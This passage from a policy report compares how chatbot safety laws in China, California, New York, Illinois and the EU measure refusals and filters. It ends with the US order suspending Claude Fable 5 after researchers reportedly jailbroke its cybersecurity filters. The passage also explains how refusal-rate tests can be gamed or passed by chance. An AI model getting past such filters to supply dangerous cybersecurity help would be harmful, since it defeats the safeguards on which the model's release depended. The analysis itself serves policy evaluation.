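The sample is large enough to tell a model that refuses 97% of such questions from one that refuses 90%. It is less reliable near the pass mark, especially if a company can try again. A model whose true refusal rate is 93% would have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh samples, so a limit on attempts would matter almost as much as the pass mark.

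A model can also meet the required average while failing completely on one subject. The refusal bank must include at least 20 questions on each of 17 risks. If a bank of 500 has only 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused the other 288 would score 96% and pass.

A bigger weakness is that companies write their own questions. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, so it would clearly fail if the minimum were 95%. The same model might pass easily if the requests were all blatant. A minimum score holds companies to the same standard only if their models are tested on the same questions or equally hard ones. The state could keep a secret bank of questions for testing every company's models, although it would have to replace the questions as they leaked.

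The tests leave out much of what can happen in open-ended conversation. They are built around questions, so they may not detect a chatbot that starts giving unsafe replies after fifty messages. Even the 90% mark is lenient over many replies. If one in ten replies to risky questions were unsafe, and failures were independent, about 65% of conversations with ten such questions would contain at least one unsafe reply.

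The refusal bank must cover 17 risks, all of them about socialist values or discrimination. Danger to physical or mental health comes under a different heading, so the bank need not include any questions about suicide. Adding some would not solve the problem, because a refusal rate is a poor measure of how well a chatbot treats someone in distress. Neither document explains how to count a safe completion.

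The meaning of a published number also depends on what the state wants the chatbot to refuse. China's figures would be just as precise if the bank of questions the chatbot must refuse contained only criticism of the government.

### Laws that require procedures or disclosure

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with vulnerable users than the other American laws in this group. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This could include a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, though the law excludes bots used only for customer service.

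An operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. For users it knows are minors, the operator must also provide break reminders at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

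SB 243 covers both filters and refusals, since an operator needs one or the other to carry out its protocol. But it sets no minimum success rate and requires no test of long conversations. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A rise in that number could mean that more users were in danger, that detection had improved or that false alarms had become more common.

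California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the largest developers and the gravest dangers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), both require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The California law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A filter against help with biological weapons is relevant to that risk, but a chatbot's reply to one suicidal teenager falls outside the definition.

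SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the company voluntarily promises a certain filter in that framework, it can face a penalty for removing the filter. This also gives lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic's more innocent explanation is that the law defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, while the company's own policy uses the term in its ordinary sense. Zvi also asks, more importantly, who decides whether a developer's risk assessment is good enough, since a company could probably satisfy the wording of a requirement without the substance.

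Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a promised filter exists and runs on the traffic it should, but judging whether it catches enough is harder without an agreed score. Anthropic already plans a roughly yearly outside review of its own policy, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

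The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and it bans systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers mentions filtering inputs and outputs, and training a model to refuse, as possible measures. But the Act does not specify how much harmful content filters must catch, how often a model must refuse harmful requests, or how often it may refuse harmless ones.

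The Act's stricter duties for "high-risk" systems mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so they do not normally cover open-ended conversation. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that laws requiring transparency were no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he wanted rigorous mandatory testing for AI models, as for cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed. Two days later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model.

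On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

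The order relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known use of its kind. Export controls fit the problem badly because an American with a working jailbreak could do as much damage as a foreigner, and a foreign customer with an innocent question posed no danger.

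The government's stated reason was national security. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* adds that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to give cybersecurity help its filters should have blocked. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", LBC reported.

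Anthropic was right that no developer can promise a model without jailbreaks. But the Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic had judged the version without these safeguards too dangerous for the public. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on its filters, and a jailbreak that easily defeated them would have been serious. Which side was right about the suspension depends on how serious the jailbreak was, and Anthropic published its draft scale for judging that only after the dispute.

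Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity filter that stopped the reported jailbreak, but stopping one known attack cannot serve as a standard for other developers. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed it, so a competitor preparing a release could not look up how strong a jailbreak would have to be to get a model withdrawn.
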